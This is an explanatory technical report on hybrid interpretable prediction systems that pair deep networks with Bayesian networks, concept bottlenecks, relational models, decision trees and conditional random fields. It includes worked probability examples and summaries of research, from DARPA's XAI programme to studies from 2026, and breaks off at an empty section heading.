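# Deep Networks Combined with Graphical Models, Relational Models and Decision Trees for Interpretable Prediction

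## What these hybrids are and what they are meant to explain

A hybrid is a prediction system with two parts. The neural part is a neural network that reads raw input such as a photograph. The interpretable part is a model that a person can inspect, such as a Bayesian network, a relational model or a decision tree, and it turns the network's output into an answer. Researchers build hybrids because deep neural networks recognise images, speech and text very well but give users little idea of how they arrived at an answer. By using the network only to recognise what is in the input and the interpretable part to make the decision, researchers hope to explain the decision with little loss of accuracy.

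*Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a hybrid of this kind for identifying German road signs. A network takes a photograph as input and outputs probabilities for the sign's colour, shape, symbol and any text on it. Each of these four attributes has several mutually exclusive values. A separate probability model then identifies the sign from the attributes. In the version the researchers built by hand, this model amounts to a small table. Each row pairs one combination of attribute values with a sign, and is weighted by how often that pairing occurs in the training data. To score a sign, the system takes each combination of attribute values, multiplies the probability the network gives it by the probability of the sign given that combination, and adds up the products. It chooses the sign with the highest total.

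As an invented example, suppose the network assigns probability 1 to a sign being red, round and bearing text, 0.7 to the text reading "30" and 0.3 to it reading "80". In the table, a red circle with 30 always means a 30 km/h limit and one with 80 always means an 80 km/h limit, so the two answers score 0.7 and 0.3. The combination that contributed most to the winning answer (red, circle, text, 30) also serves as the explanation. Chen and colleagues call it the most probable explanation, and this combination appears among their published examples. They also explain wrong answers by searching for the change in the attribute probabilities that would have favoured the right sign. In one road-sign case, a different reading of the text was enough.

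The dataset holds 39,209 images, a tenth of them set aside for testing. The hand-built version identified 99.94% of the test signs correctly, matching a plain deep network. Road signs are a favourable test, though, because their designers chose colours, shapes and symbols to tell them apart. On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, the better of the two versions Chen and colleagues tried was 87.3% accurate, compared with 93.4% for the plain network.

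Another limit, which accuracy figures don't show, is that the explanation begins at "red" and "circle". How the network got from pixels to "red" is as obscure as in any other deep network. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that the network might have learned to identify an attribute from the background of the photograph.

### Why a deep network is hard to read

A deep network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a simple function, and training adjusts the weights until the final outputs are right. In image networks, according to Gunning's (2017) progress update *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, units in the early layers respond to simple shapes and units in later layers to complex structures and abstract concepts. Anyone with the model file can print every weight, but there are millions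 of them, in the largest models trillions, and usually no single weight stands for a fact such as "the sign is red". Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, counts deep networks as black boxes because they are too complicated for any human to comprehend, and distinguishes them from models that are black boxes only because a company keeps them secret.

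One response, called post hoc explanation, is to leave the network as it is and explain it afterwards with a separate method. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output. Other methods fit a simple model to the network's inputs and outputs and use it as the explanation.

Rudin argues that people should not rely on such methods for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matched the network's computation everywhere could replace the network, so a separate explanation must differ from it somewhere, and the user does not know where. For example, a simple model that agrees with the network on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. Even full agreement on the answers would not make the explanation faithful, meaning that it describes how the network computed them. Rudin's example is a model that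 uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a second model could reproduce many of the predictions using race, and a judge reading it would wrongly conclude that the original model used race. Rudin recommends building models that people can read from the start, so that the model's own computation serves as the explanation.

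The last step of this argument is the hardest to answer. The first is weaker than it sounds, because a summary can leave things out without being false. Rudin in effect allows for this by proposing to call such outputs "trends" or "summary statistics" of the predictions. But the omissions can still be serious. In one of Rudin's illustrations, the saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for one photograph of a dog. They show which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, likewise find that post hoc methods have difficulty capturing how a trained network processes its input.

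A hybrid follows Rudin's advice for half of the system. In the road-sign recogniser, the table computes the answer from the attributes, so an explanation read from the table is faithful to that step. The step from pixels to attributes is still the kind of black box Rudin describes, perhaps with a saliency map to explain it.

### Structured and causal explanations

The interpretable part is there to supply two things that a saliency map or a list of important features lacks.

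A structured explanation shows which facts combined to give the answer, and how. A list of scores might rate "red", "circle" and "30" as important, but it would not show whether the number alone was enough to identify the sign, or whether the colour mattered only because the sign was round. The table does show this. When Chen and colleagues removed one attribute at a time, the road-sign recogniser lost little accuracy without colour or shape, but a lot without text or symbol. A reader could have worked out why from the table, because the word "stop" identifies a stop sign with or without its red octagon, but speed limit signs differ only in their numbers.

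A causal explanation tells the user what would change if some fact were different. The claim can be about the model or about the world. Rudin gives the example of a refused loan applicant who learns that the application would have succeeded with $1,000 less debt. That may be true of the lender's model, but the model may not be a reliable guide to whether paying off $1,000 would actually make the applicant more likely to repay the loan. The altered text reading in the road-sign case is also a claim about the model. Anyone can check it without a theory of what causes road signs, by changing the number in the network's output and running the table again. Claims about the world require more than this, as a small Bayesian network can show.

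### Bayesian networks, relational models and decision trees

A graphical model combines a joint probability distribution over several variables with a graph that shows which variables depend directly on which. In a Bayesian network, one kind of graphical model, the variables are connected by arrows that never form a loop, and each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it.

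A simple example has two variables, rain and a wet road, with an arrow from rain to wet road. The tables contain three numbers. The probability of rain, P(rain), is 0.2. The probability of a wet road given rain, P(wet | rain), is 0.9. The probability of a wet road without rain is 0.1, since someone may have washed a car. A driver sees that the road is wet and wants to know how likely it is that it rained.

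- Rain and a wet road together: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18
- No rain and a wet road: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- Wet road in total: 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26
- P(rain | wet) = 0.18 / 0.26 = 0.69

Seeing the wet road raises the probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.69, and a reader can check every step of the calculation. Someone who thinks 0.69 is too high can identify which of the three numbers they disagree with. The same tables can be used to answer other questions. If the road is dry, for example, the probability of rain falls to 0.02 / 0.74, or about 0.03.

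In a hybrid version of this example, a neural network takes a photograph of the road and outputs a probability of 0.8 that it is wet. Weighting the two answers above by the network's output gives a probability of rain of 0.8 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.56. As in the road-sign example, this calculation assumes that once the attributes are known, the photograph provides no further information about the answer. Chen and colleagues call this assumption sufficient attributes. It would fail if the photograph also showed an open umbrella, which is evidence of rain beyond the wet road.

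Suppose instead that someone wets the road with a hose. The probability of rain stays at 0.2, because hosing a road does not cause rain. Setting a variable from outside like this is called an intervention, written do(road = wet), and it cuts the variable off from its usual causes. The Bayesian network gives the right answer only because its arrow runs from cause to effect. We could build a second network with the arrow running from wet road to rain. In that network, the probability of a wet road is 0.26, and the probability of rain is 0.69 if the road is wet and 0.03 if it is dry. Apart from rounding, the two networks assign the same probability to every combination of rain and road, so observations alone cannot distinguish them. But if we read the second network's arrow as causal, it implies that hosing the road raises the probability of rain to 0.69. We can reject that network because we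 know that wet roads do not cause rain, which we could not learn from these probabilities.

A relational model defines probabilities for kinds of objects and the relations between them, and applies the same probabilities to every object of a kind. For example, a single rule might cover every road in every town: the road is wet with probability 0.9 if it rains in the town, and 0.1 otherwise. For a town with three roads, the system writes out the rule three times, a step known as grounding, and all three copies share one rain variable. Before any observation, a given road is wet with probability 0.26. Once a camera finds one road wet, the probability of rain rises to 0.69, and the probability that another road in the same town is wet rises to 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.1 = 0.65. The shared rain variable explains this increase.

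A decision tree is a sequence of questions in which each answer determines the next question. For a road sign, the first question might be whether it is an octagon. If it is, the tree classifies it as a stop sign. If not, the next question is whether it carries a number. If it does, it is a speed limit sign, and if not, the next question is about its symbol. The explanation for a given sign is the path it took ("not an octagon, carries a number"), and the user can see at each fork which different answer would have sent the sign elsewhere. Such a tree holds no probabilities for the attributes themselves, so unlike a Bayesian network over the same variables, it cannot run in reverse to guess a sign's colour from its name. Trees are also hard to train together with networks. A network learns through small adjustments to its weights in a direction that reduces the error, and a yes-or-no question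 provides no such direction, which is why Ji and colleagues describe ordinary trees as incompatible with end-to-end training.

None of these models is readable just because of its type. Rudin notes that older methods of growing trees can produce a tree with 200 conditions when one with five would be as accurate, and few people will follow a path through that many. A Bayesian network with hundreds of variables, some of them unnamed, is no easier to follow.

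### Where the research programme came from

Much of the work on combining networks with readable models took shape around a programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran from May 2017 to 2021. The agency's August 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, sought machine learning methods that produce more explainable models while still performing well, and explanations that let users understand a system, trust it to the right degree and manage it. The intended users were end users, such as intelligence analysts and operators of autonomous vehicles, rather than engineers. David Gunning, who ran the programme, explained why in a January 2019 interview, TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence*. One analyst had told him that algorithms recommended items for her to investigate, but she had to put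 her own name on the recommendation she passed on and would be blamed if it was wrong.

DARPA's call outlined three strategies. Under "deep explanation", researchers would alter deep networks so that they learn features people can name, or train a second network to generate explanations. Under "interpretable models", they would develop techniques that learn "more structured, interpretable, or causal models", such as short lists of if-then rules with probabilities attached, or models of causal relationships. Under "model induction", another name for post hoc explanation, they would experiment on a finished model from the outside and infer an approximate model that people can follow.

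Hybrids do not fit neatly into this scheme. The call uses the word "hybrid" under deep explanation, and it presents interpretable models as an alternative to deep learning, worth pursuing "even if their performance is less than optimal". By 2019 the description had changed. According to TechTalks, Gunning explained that projects in this second category supplement deep learning with inherently explainable models, such as probabilistic relational models or advanced decision trees. The wording is the interviewer's paraphrase, so it is limited evidence, but it matches what hybrids do, which is to use a readable model alongside a network instead of replacing the network.

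*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes eleven teams that developed systems and a twelfth, of psychologists, that studied what makes an explanation good. Four of the teams relied on graphical, logical or other simple models, and two of those four built something close to a hybrid. A team led from the University of California, Los Angeles, used deep networks to extract features from images and video, and on top of these placed and-or graphs, diagrams that break a scene or an action into its parts and list the alternative forms each part can take. The system produced a labelled diagram of the scene, from which it could draw explanations. A team led from the University of Texas at Dallas worked with tractable models, whose exact answers a computer can find in time that grows modestly with the model's size. These included decision trees, cutset networks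 (decision trees that end in small graphical models) and forms of probabilistic logic, and the team devised ways to combine them with neural networks. It tried the system on recognising activities in cooking videos, with an interface that let users correct the model.

The other two teams left the prediction to the deep network. Researchers at Texas A&M University trained simple models to mimic deep ones and used the simple models to explain the predictions. Rudin's objection applies fully to this design. Charles River Analytics, which says its four-year contract was worth close to $8 million, looked inside a trained network for concepts that users had defined, removed or restored each concept, and recorded how the output changed. It used the results to build a causal model of the network, written as a probabilistic program. This explanation is also post hoc, and Gunning and Aha list it as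 such, but its causal claims are better supported than most because the researchers intervened on the network rather than only observing it.

The programme's best-known product may be a chart that plots the performance of machine learning methods against their explainability. Deep learning is high on performance and low on explainability, decision trees are at the opposite corner, and Bayesian networks and other graphical models are in between. The chart is not evidence that accuracy comes at the expense of interpretability, although people have often taken it that way. Its explainability axis is labelled "notional" in the slides that Gunning (2016) showed to prospective applicants, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, and still was in Turek's 2021 slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Gunning and Aha call the chart a "notional graph", and Rudin observes that no data went into it and that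 its axes have no units. Whether the trade-off exists has to be measured for each task, and the results above for road signs and animal photographs already differ.

DARPA described graphical models inconsistently. The chart shows them as more explainable than neural networks, but the call for proposals and the article by Gunning and Aha list probabilistic graphical models, along with deep learning, among the opaque techniques that created the problem. Both descriptions can be right, because a graphical model is easy to follow when it covers five named attributes but not when it is learned from data and has thousands of unnamed variables.

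Turek's slides also report user studies with about 12,700 participants. They preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for help to matter. Research has since moved towards building the readable part into the model. In *Symbols and Neurons*, a review published in July 2026, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano examined 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025 that use rules, trees, logic or similar structures to explain or constrain deep networks. They class 123 of these (45%) as hybrids, using the word somewhat more broadly than this report does, and 79 as studies that extract rules or trees from a network after training. After 2020, the number of extraction studies levelled off while hybrids multiplied. Throughout the period, few studies tested their explanations on people.

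## How the network passes its findings to the interpretable part

In most hybrids, the network has a fixed list of concepts, such as "red" or "has wings", and passes on a probability for each. If the interpretable part receives nothing else, researchers call the design a concept bottleneck, because any information used from the photograph has to pass through these concepts.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named these models in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and showed how to turn an ordinary network into one. They resize one layer to have one unit per concept, and during training they penalise each unit when its output differs from a human label for that concept. By 2009, researchers were already using predicted concepts as an intermediate step in recognising faces and animals, but networks that went straight from pixels to answers soon proved more accurate.

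Koh and colleagues tried the design on two tasks. One model graded arthritis in knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other identified 200 species of bird from 112 yes-or-no concepts such as "has black wings". For each species, the bird model computes a weighted sum of the concepts, which a person can read. The x-ray model passes its ten concepts to a second, smaller neural network, so a radiologist could check the concepts but not easily follow how the network turns them into a grade.

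### Three ways to train the two halves

In separate training, the network learns to predict the concept labels, while the second half learns to predict the answer from the true labels. The second half receives the network's predictions only at test time. In sequential training, the network learns first, and the second half then learns from the network's predictions, mistakes included. In joint training, both halves learn together by minimising a single sum:

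error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

The researchers choose the weight λ. At zero, nothing ties the units to their concepts and the result is a plain network. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues measured these errors on test data:

| Training | Error in x-ray grade (root mean square) | Birds misidentified | Bird concepts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
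| Separate | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Plain network | 0.441 | 17.5% | not applicable |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on x-rays, and the small differences between regimes are within the variation between training runs. It lowered accuracy on birds, though joint training recovered more than half of the loss. A concept error of 3.4% means that the network gets about four of the 112 concepts wrong in each photograph.

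Joint training is the better choice for accuracy alone, but separate training works better when someone will correct the model's concepts. A correction replaces a wrongly predicted concept with its true value and recomputes the answer. Correcting two concepts per x-ray cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When Koh and colleagues corrected all ten, the separately trained model did best, which makes sense because its second half had learned from true values. They also trained a joint model with λ at 0.01 instead of 1, and correcting its concepts made the grades slightly worse. Its unit for bone spurs no longer represented bone spurs closely enough for the true value to help. This is related to leakage, in which concept scores carry extra information about the answer. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that a joint model with a single concept predicted the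 answer far better than that concept's true value could. All these corrections came from the datasets' own labels, so the results show what would happen if the person correcting the model never made a mistake.

Koh and colleagues also tested whether a bottleneck helps when a network relies on the background. They pasted each bird species onto one type of scenery for training and shuffled the scenery for testing. The plain network misidentified 63% of the birds, and the bottleneck models 48 to 50%. Many species share a concept such as "black wings", so during training the concept appeared against many backgrounds and the network was less likely to associate it with any one of them. The bottleneck models still relied heavily on the scenery, since they got about half the birds wrong.

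### From concept probabilities to an answer

A weighted sum is one way to get from concepts to an answer. If the interpretable part is a probability model, the method that Chen and colleagues use to score road signs can be written as:

P(y | x) = Σₐ P(y | a) × Πₖ P(aₖ | x)

Here x is the photograph, y is an answer, a is one complete combination of attribute values, and aₖ is the value of attribute k in that combination. The network supplies P(aₖ | x), and the interpretable part supplies P(y | a). Π means multiplying over all the attributes, and Σ means adding over all the combinations.

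The formula is a simplified form of the law of total probability, by which P(y | x) always equals the sum of P(y | a, x) × P(a | x) over all combinations a. The simplification relies on two assumptions.

- **The attributes suffice for the answer.** An open umbrella in the photograph of the wet road would violate this assumption. Where it holds, P(y | a, x) becomes P(y | a).
- **The attributes are independent given the input.** Once we have the photograph, learning the colour tells us nothing more about the shape, so P(a | x) becomes a product of separate probabilities.

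Chen and colleagues defend the independence assumption by arguing that a photograph of a road sign fully shows each attribute, but a blurred photograph might not. Suppose the sign is equally likely to be a red octagon or a blue circle. The network can output only a probability of 0.5 for each colour and 0.5 for each shape. Multiplying these gives a red circle a probability of 0.25, even though it is impossible. The assumption therefore limits what a hybrid can represent, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

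Suppose the network gives a sign a probability of 0.9 of being red (otherwise blue) and 0.8 of being an octagon (otherwise a circle). The interpretable part assigns a probability of being a stop sign to each combination: 0.98 for a red octagon, 0.05 for a red circle, and 0.01 for a blue sign of either shape.

| Combination | Probability from the network | Probability of a stop sign | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
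| Red octagon | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.7056 |
| Red circle | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.0090 |
| Blue octagon | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.0008 |
| Blue circle | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

The products add up to 0.72. Nearly all of that comes from the red octagon, which is therefore the most probable explanation. If a person corrects the shape to "octagon", the circle rows disappear and the probability of a stop sign rises to 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.88. The correction leaves the probability of red at 0.9, although an octagonal sign is very likely to be red. Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, developed a hybrid in which correcting one attribute also updates others that depend on it.

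The sum becomes unmanageable as the list of concepts grows. Two attributes with two values each have four combinations, but the 112 bird concepts have about 5 × 10³³. Grouping concepts into attributes helps, because ten colours become one attribute with ten values instead of ten yes-or-no concepts with 1,024 combinations. Chen and colleagues also found that grouping raised the network's concept accuracy on animal photographs from 82.2% to 89.7%, although the predicted probabilities were slightly further from the true ones on average.

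Chen and colleagues also proved that, under the two assumptions, the hybrid's error is at most the sum of the network's errors on each attribute plus twice the probability model's error. They measure error as the distance between the predicted and true distributions. Improving either the network or the probability model lowers this bound but may not reduce the hybrid's actual error.

### Hard labels, probabilities and noisy sensors

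In the simplest handover, the network passes on only the most likely value of each attribute, known as a hard label. In the example, the interpretable part would receive "red, octagon" and return 0.98. The explanation is easy to follow, but the result would still be 0.98 if the network had given "octagon" a probability of only 0.51, whereas the formula would return 0.47.

Passing on probabilities keeps the uncertainty, but the result depends on how the interpretable part uses them. The formula computes an answer for every combination of values and then averages the answers. Other designs insert the probabilities into a rule meant for zeros and ones. Suppose a rule identifies a stop sign when the values for "red" and "octagon" add up to more than 1.5. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the total is 1.7, so the rule returns "stop sign" with no sign of doubt. Averaging over the combinations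 would instead give "stop sign" a probability of 0.72. Separate training creates a similar mismatch. In *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), for instance, the second half learns from true values but receives probabilities at test time.

In their sequential and joint bird models, Koh and colleagues passed on the network's raw scores, which can be any number, instead of probabilities. To correct a concept, they had to pick a score to stand for "true", and they used one near the top of the range seen in training. When they switched a joint model to probabilities, corrections worked better, but the error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

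A graphical model can also treat the network as a noisy sensor. It has one variable for the true shape and another for the network's reading, with a table of how often each true shape produces each reading. Bayes' rule combines the reading with how common each shape is. Suppose the network learned from equal numbers of octagons and circles, so that an output of 0.8 means the odds in favour of an octagon are 4 to 1 from the photograph alone. If only one sign in ten on a particular road is an octagon, the odds before looking are 1 to 9. Multiplying these odds gives 4 to 9, or a probability of 0.31 that the sign is an octagon.

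The same method can use knowledge of how common each combination of attributes is. Suppose there are no blue octagons and the other three combinations are equally common. The blue octagon row in the table above then drops to zero, the other rows scale up so that they sum to 1, and the probability of a stop sign rises from 0.72 to 0.78. Chen and Zhao derive a similar update for interventions, multiplying the network's output by the ratio of the new probability of a combination to the old one. They call the setting for this update "simplistic" because it requires the attributes to be the only direct causes of the image. Lighting and camera angle also affect a real photograph.

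### Training through the interpretable part

Joint training must determine how the network's concept probabilities should change when the answer is wrong. Calculus can do this if the interpretable part consists only of sums and products. In the road-sign example, the probability of a stop sign is 0.883 if the shape is certainly an octagon and 0.046 if it is certainly a circle. The difference, 0.837, is the gradient of the answer with respect to P(octagon), so each increase of 0.01 in P(octagon) raises the answer by about 0.008. If the photograph does show a stop sign, training multiplies the gradient by the rates at which the network's weights affect P(octagon) and adjusts the weights so that P(octagon) rises.

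Training can adjust the entries in the interpretable part in the same way. The answer changes by 0.72 times any change in the entry for red octagons, but by only 0.02 times any change in the entry for blue circles, so training on this photograph would barely alter the blue circle entry. An ordinary decision tree provides no such gradient.

Chen and colleagues first train the network on attribute labels, then build the probability model, and finally adjust both together. On animal photographs, the last stage raised the accuracy of their hand-built version from 23.5% to 68.5%. Accuracy on road signs was already 99.85%, so it could improve very little. The last stage penalises only errors in the final answer, so the network can label a circle as an octagon without penalty if the answer is right. Only the earlier training teaches the network to match attributes to their labels. In the hand-built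 animal model, the most probable explanation matched the true attributes less often than in the other models. Chen and colleagues suspect that the hand-built probabilities were too crude, but a change in what the attributes represent during the last stage could have had the same effect.

### Where concept labels come from

A hybrid usually needs labels for its concepts as well as its answers. The bird dataset has 312 yes-or-no labels for each of 11,788 photographs, or about 3.7 million in total. Each label came from one crowdworker with no expertise in birds, and one worker might call a belly red where another would call it rufous. To reduce these inconsistencies, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, applied the result to every photograph of that species and dropped the rarer concepts, which left 112. The resulting labels describe the species rather than the individual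 photograph, so a crow with its wings hidden is still labelled "black wings". A network could therefore score well on concepts by recognising the species and then giving the labels that go with it.

Expert labels have gaps too. A single radiologist judged most of the x-ray concepts, and for patients who never showed clear arthritis, the researchers filled in most concepts as absent. Still, concept labels can reduce the amount of training data needed. On x-rays, the sequential model matched the plain network with about a quarter of the data, though bottlenecks brought no comparable reduction on birds.

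Vision-language models, which relate images to text, are a cheaper source of concept labels than people. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from three such models with human ones, measuring precision (the share of the model's "present" labels that were right) and recall (the share of concepts present that the model found). On birds, Grounding DINO reached 97% precision and 90% recall. On celebrity faces, none of the three models exceeded 69% on either measure. On computer-generated pictures of simple coloured objects, the best precision was 32%, perhaps because such pictures look unlike the models' training data.

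De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, tested GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model from 2025. Its labels agreed with crowdworkers' bird labels 69.5% of the time when it received 25 photographs in a grid, and 74.0% when it received them one at a time. Some of the disagreement must come from the crowdworkers' errors. For ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the researchers estimated that partial labelling would cost $370 with grids and $9,250 with single images. They also warn against the popular shortcut of checking each photograph only for concepts already associated with its class. Labels made this way reveal the class, and a model trained on them could identify birds even after the researchers replaced the concept names with random words.

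The pattern of errors in concept labels can matter more than their number. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, used simple drawings whose concepts they knew exactly. When they flipped 25% of the labels at random, the trained model still predicted concepts with 98% accuracy, because random errors pull the weights in different directions and largely cancel out. With labels from CLIP, a vision-language model, accuracy fell to 56%. Systematic errors, such as marking "boat" wherever there is water, pull the weights in the same direction and so do not cancel out.

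The problem did not show in the accuracy of the final answers. A second half trained on the predicted concepts reached at least 99% in all these cases, because it adapted to whatever the concepts had come to mean. When Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced it with the correct rule for getting from true concepts to answers, accuracy was 98% with random errors, 54% with CLIP's labels and 4% with Grounding DINO's, while guessing would give about 3%. Drawings are a hard test for models that learned mainly from photographs, so the loss of accuracy may be smaller on ordinary images. Using labels from another dataset carries a similar risk. A model that learned its concepts from visually different images was 98% accurate on those images but 77% accurate on the drawings.

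A compromise is to have experts label a few images and spread their labels to similar ones. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, did this with about 340 images per dataset, using a vision model to judge similarity. On birds, their better version scored 0.89 for concept prediction (where 1 is perfect), compared with 0.86 for a standard bottleneck trained on every label and 0.79 for the best method that relied on a vision-language model alone. On faces, it scored at most 0.69, compared with 0.77 for full labelling. The stronger vision model probably explains part of the result on birds, because with CLIP as the vision model, a simple classifier trained on all the bird labels was still about 3 percentage points ahead.

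Their method also produced more trustworthy probabilities. Its calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, was 0.02 to 0.04 across four datasets, compared with 0.32 to 0.41 for the fully labelled bottleneck. This matters for any hybrid that uses the formula above, because an output of 0.8 for "octagon" is sound input only if about 80% of signs given that output are octagons.

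## Bayesian networks and random fields joined to neural networks

The formula for combining concept probabilities treats the attributes as independent given the photograph. A graphical model can drop this assumption because its links show which variables tend to go together. Researchers have attached neural networks to such graphs in several ways, and what a person can learn from the graph depends mostly on whether its variables have names.

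### The questions a graph can answer

*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks for Medical Imaging using Concept Graphs* (2020) describes a simple Bayesian network for grading diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from signs a doctor could name, such as haemorrhages and exudates (fatty deposits). In an example with invented numbers, 20% of patients have severe disease and the rest have mild disease. Haemorrhages appear in 60% of severe cases and exudates in 55%, while each appears in 10% of mild cases. Arrows run from severity to each sign.

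A marginal query asks for the probability of one variable, whatever the values of the others. For haemorrhages it is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20. The other queries start from evidence. If a photograph shows haemorrhages but is too blurred to show exudates, four combinations remain possible:

| Severity | Exudates | Probability given haemorrhages |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | Yes | 0.33 |
| Severe | No | 0.27 |
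| Mild | Yes | 0.04 |
| Mild | No | 0.36 |

A conditional query computes the probability of one variable given the known values of others. Here the probability of severe disease is 0.33 + 0.27 = 0.60. If a sharper photograph showed no exudates, that probability would fall to 0.27 / 0.63 = 0.43, and the grade would change. The lower figure is the model's estimate given a different photograph. Removing the exudates themselves would not make the disease milder, because the arrow runs from severity to exudates.

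The third query asks for the most probable assignment, the single most likely combination of values for all unobserved variables. In the table it is "mild, no exudates", although severe disease is more likely overall. A system that took its answer from one query and its explanation from the other would contradict itself. Chen and colleagues avoid this in their road-sign recogniser by fixing the answer first and then looking for the combination that contributes most to it.

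All of these queries concern the evidence. *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (2014) distinguishes explaining evidence (why the observed variables have the values they do) from explaining the reasoning that led to a result. The reasoning is harder to explain for a Bayesian network than for methods designed to imitate human reasoning, because the network follows the rules of probability. The table above is correct, but a doctor may still find it odd that the most likely combination includes the less likely grade.

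### A Bayesian network after a deep network

The most direct arrangement attaches a Bayesian network to the output of a deep network. *Using Graphical Models as Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Le, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2019) does this with Deep Explainable Bayesian Networks, in which the deep network processes an image or text and the Bayesian network supplies the explanation. On standard image and text classification tasks, the system was about as accurate as models that gave no explanations. The average accuracy of its explanations ranged from 68.3% to 84.8%. At the lower figure, close to a third of the explanatory content was wrong, so a user who trusted the explanations because the predictions were accurate would often be misled.

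Named variables also have drawbacks. The retinopathy paper calls a Bayesian network over named signs "completely transparent" but warns that such a network can't easily match a deep network's accuracy, and that labels for all the relevant signs are generally unavailable.

Some researchers avoid this drawback by fitting the Bayesian network after training the neural network. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Intersect Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2022) describes one such tool, PGM-Explainer, for networks that take graphs as input. It randomly alters some of the input nodes many times, records which alterations changed the prediction, and learns a Bayesian network from these records. In *Explanation of Deep Learning Models via Logic Rules Enhanced by Embeddings Analysis*, Contreras, Schumacher and Calvaresi (2024) extract if-then rules from a trained food recommender and then build the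 probability model from those rules, which keeps the number of variables small. Both explanations are post hoc, so Rudin's objection to post hoc explanations applies to them, however readable the resulting graph is.

Most work from 2025 and 2026 still uses the readable model in computing the prediction. The road-sign recogniser and its causal successor by Chen and Zhao do this. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, from August 2026, does it by rewriting a Bayesian model as a neural network. The network predicts how people play the number game, in which they see a few numbers and judge which others belong to the same set. Each hidden unit stands for one hypothesis, such as "even numbers", and its activation equals the probability of that hypothesis given the numbers shown.

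Suppose there are only two hypotheses, even numbers up to 100 (50 of them) and powers of two from 2 to 64 (six of them), both equally likely at first. If a number drawn at random from the set is 16, the odds favour powers of two by 1/6 to 1/50. The powers-of-two unit then holds 0.89 and the even-number unit 0.11. The network gives 10 a probability of 0.11 of belonging to the set, because only the even-number hypothesis includes it. The researchers start training from the Bayesian model's values and adjust the weights to fit people's answers. Starting from these values makes every unit readable, but the adjustment can make a unit stop matching its label, as joint training did to the bone-spur unit in the x-ray model.

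*Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025) also joins a neural network to an interpretable model, here an additive one. The network predicts five concepts from a photograph of a face or a pet, and the additive model sums the effects of single concepts and of combinations to produce an answer. It predicted better than a plain weighted sum, which the paper attributes to the combinations. "Bayesian" here refers to uncertainty about the model's weights, so there is no graph to query. The concept labels came from CLIP, which makes systematic errors that Schmalwasser and colleagues measured.

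### Random fields with scores from a network

A conditional random field is a graphical model of several outputs at once, such as the letters of a word or the parts of a scene. Its links have no direction. Instead of probability tables it has scores, also called potentials, which are high for combinations that fit well:

P(y | x) = (1 / Z(x)) × Πᵢ ψᵢ(yᵢ, x) × Πᵢⱼ ψᵢⱼ(yᵢ, yⱼ)

Here x is the image and yᵢ is the value of output i. The score ψᵢ measures how well that value fits the image, and ψᵢⱼ measures how well two linked values fit each other. Z(x) sums the product of the scores over every combination of output values, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the usual hybrid, a neural network computes the scores ψᵢ.

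Suppose a system reads a two-letter fragment whose first letter is certainly "q". For the second letter, the network gives "v" a score of 3 and "u" a score of 2. A table of letter pairs gives "qu" a score of 20 and "qv" a score of 1. Multiplying the scores gives 2 × 20 = 40 for "qu" and 3 × 1 = 3 for "qv", so the probability of "u" is 40 / 43 = 0.93. A reader can see that the network's score for "v" was slightly higher, but the letter-pair table outweighed it.

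According to *Learning Deep Structured Models* (2014), researchers were training neural networks jointly with graphical models as early as 1997, to separate words and recognise characters at the same time. These early systems needed graphs simple enough for exact calculation. The 2014 paper presented a training method for graphs where exact calculation is too hard. In its experiments, deeper networks and more links among the outputs each improved accuracy on noisy images of words and on image classification.

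More flexible scores are harder to interpret. *Contextual Explanation Networks* (2017) points out that with linear scores, each parameter can measure the association between two variables. If a network also computes the pair scores, the model becomes more powerful, but its parameters no longer show those associations. In the letter example, such a network would compute a new spelling table from each photograph, and the table for one photograph would not hold for the next. The paper proposes keeping the explanatory model simple and letting the network adapt it to the context of each case.

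### And-Or graphs

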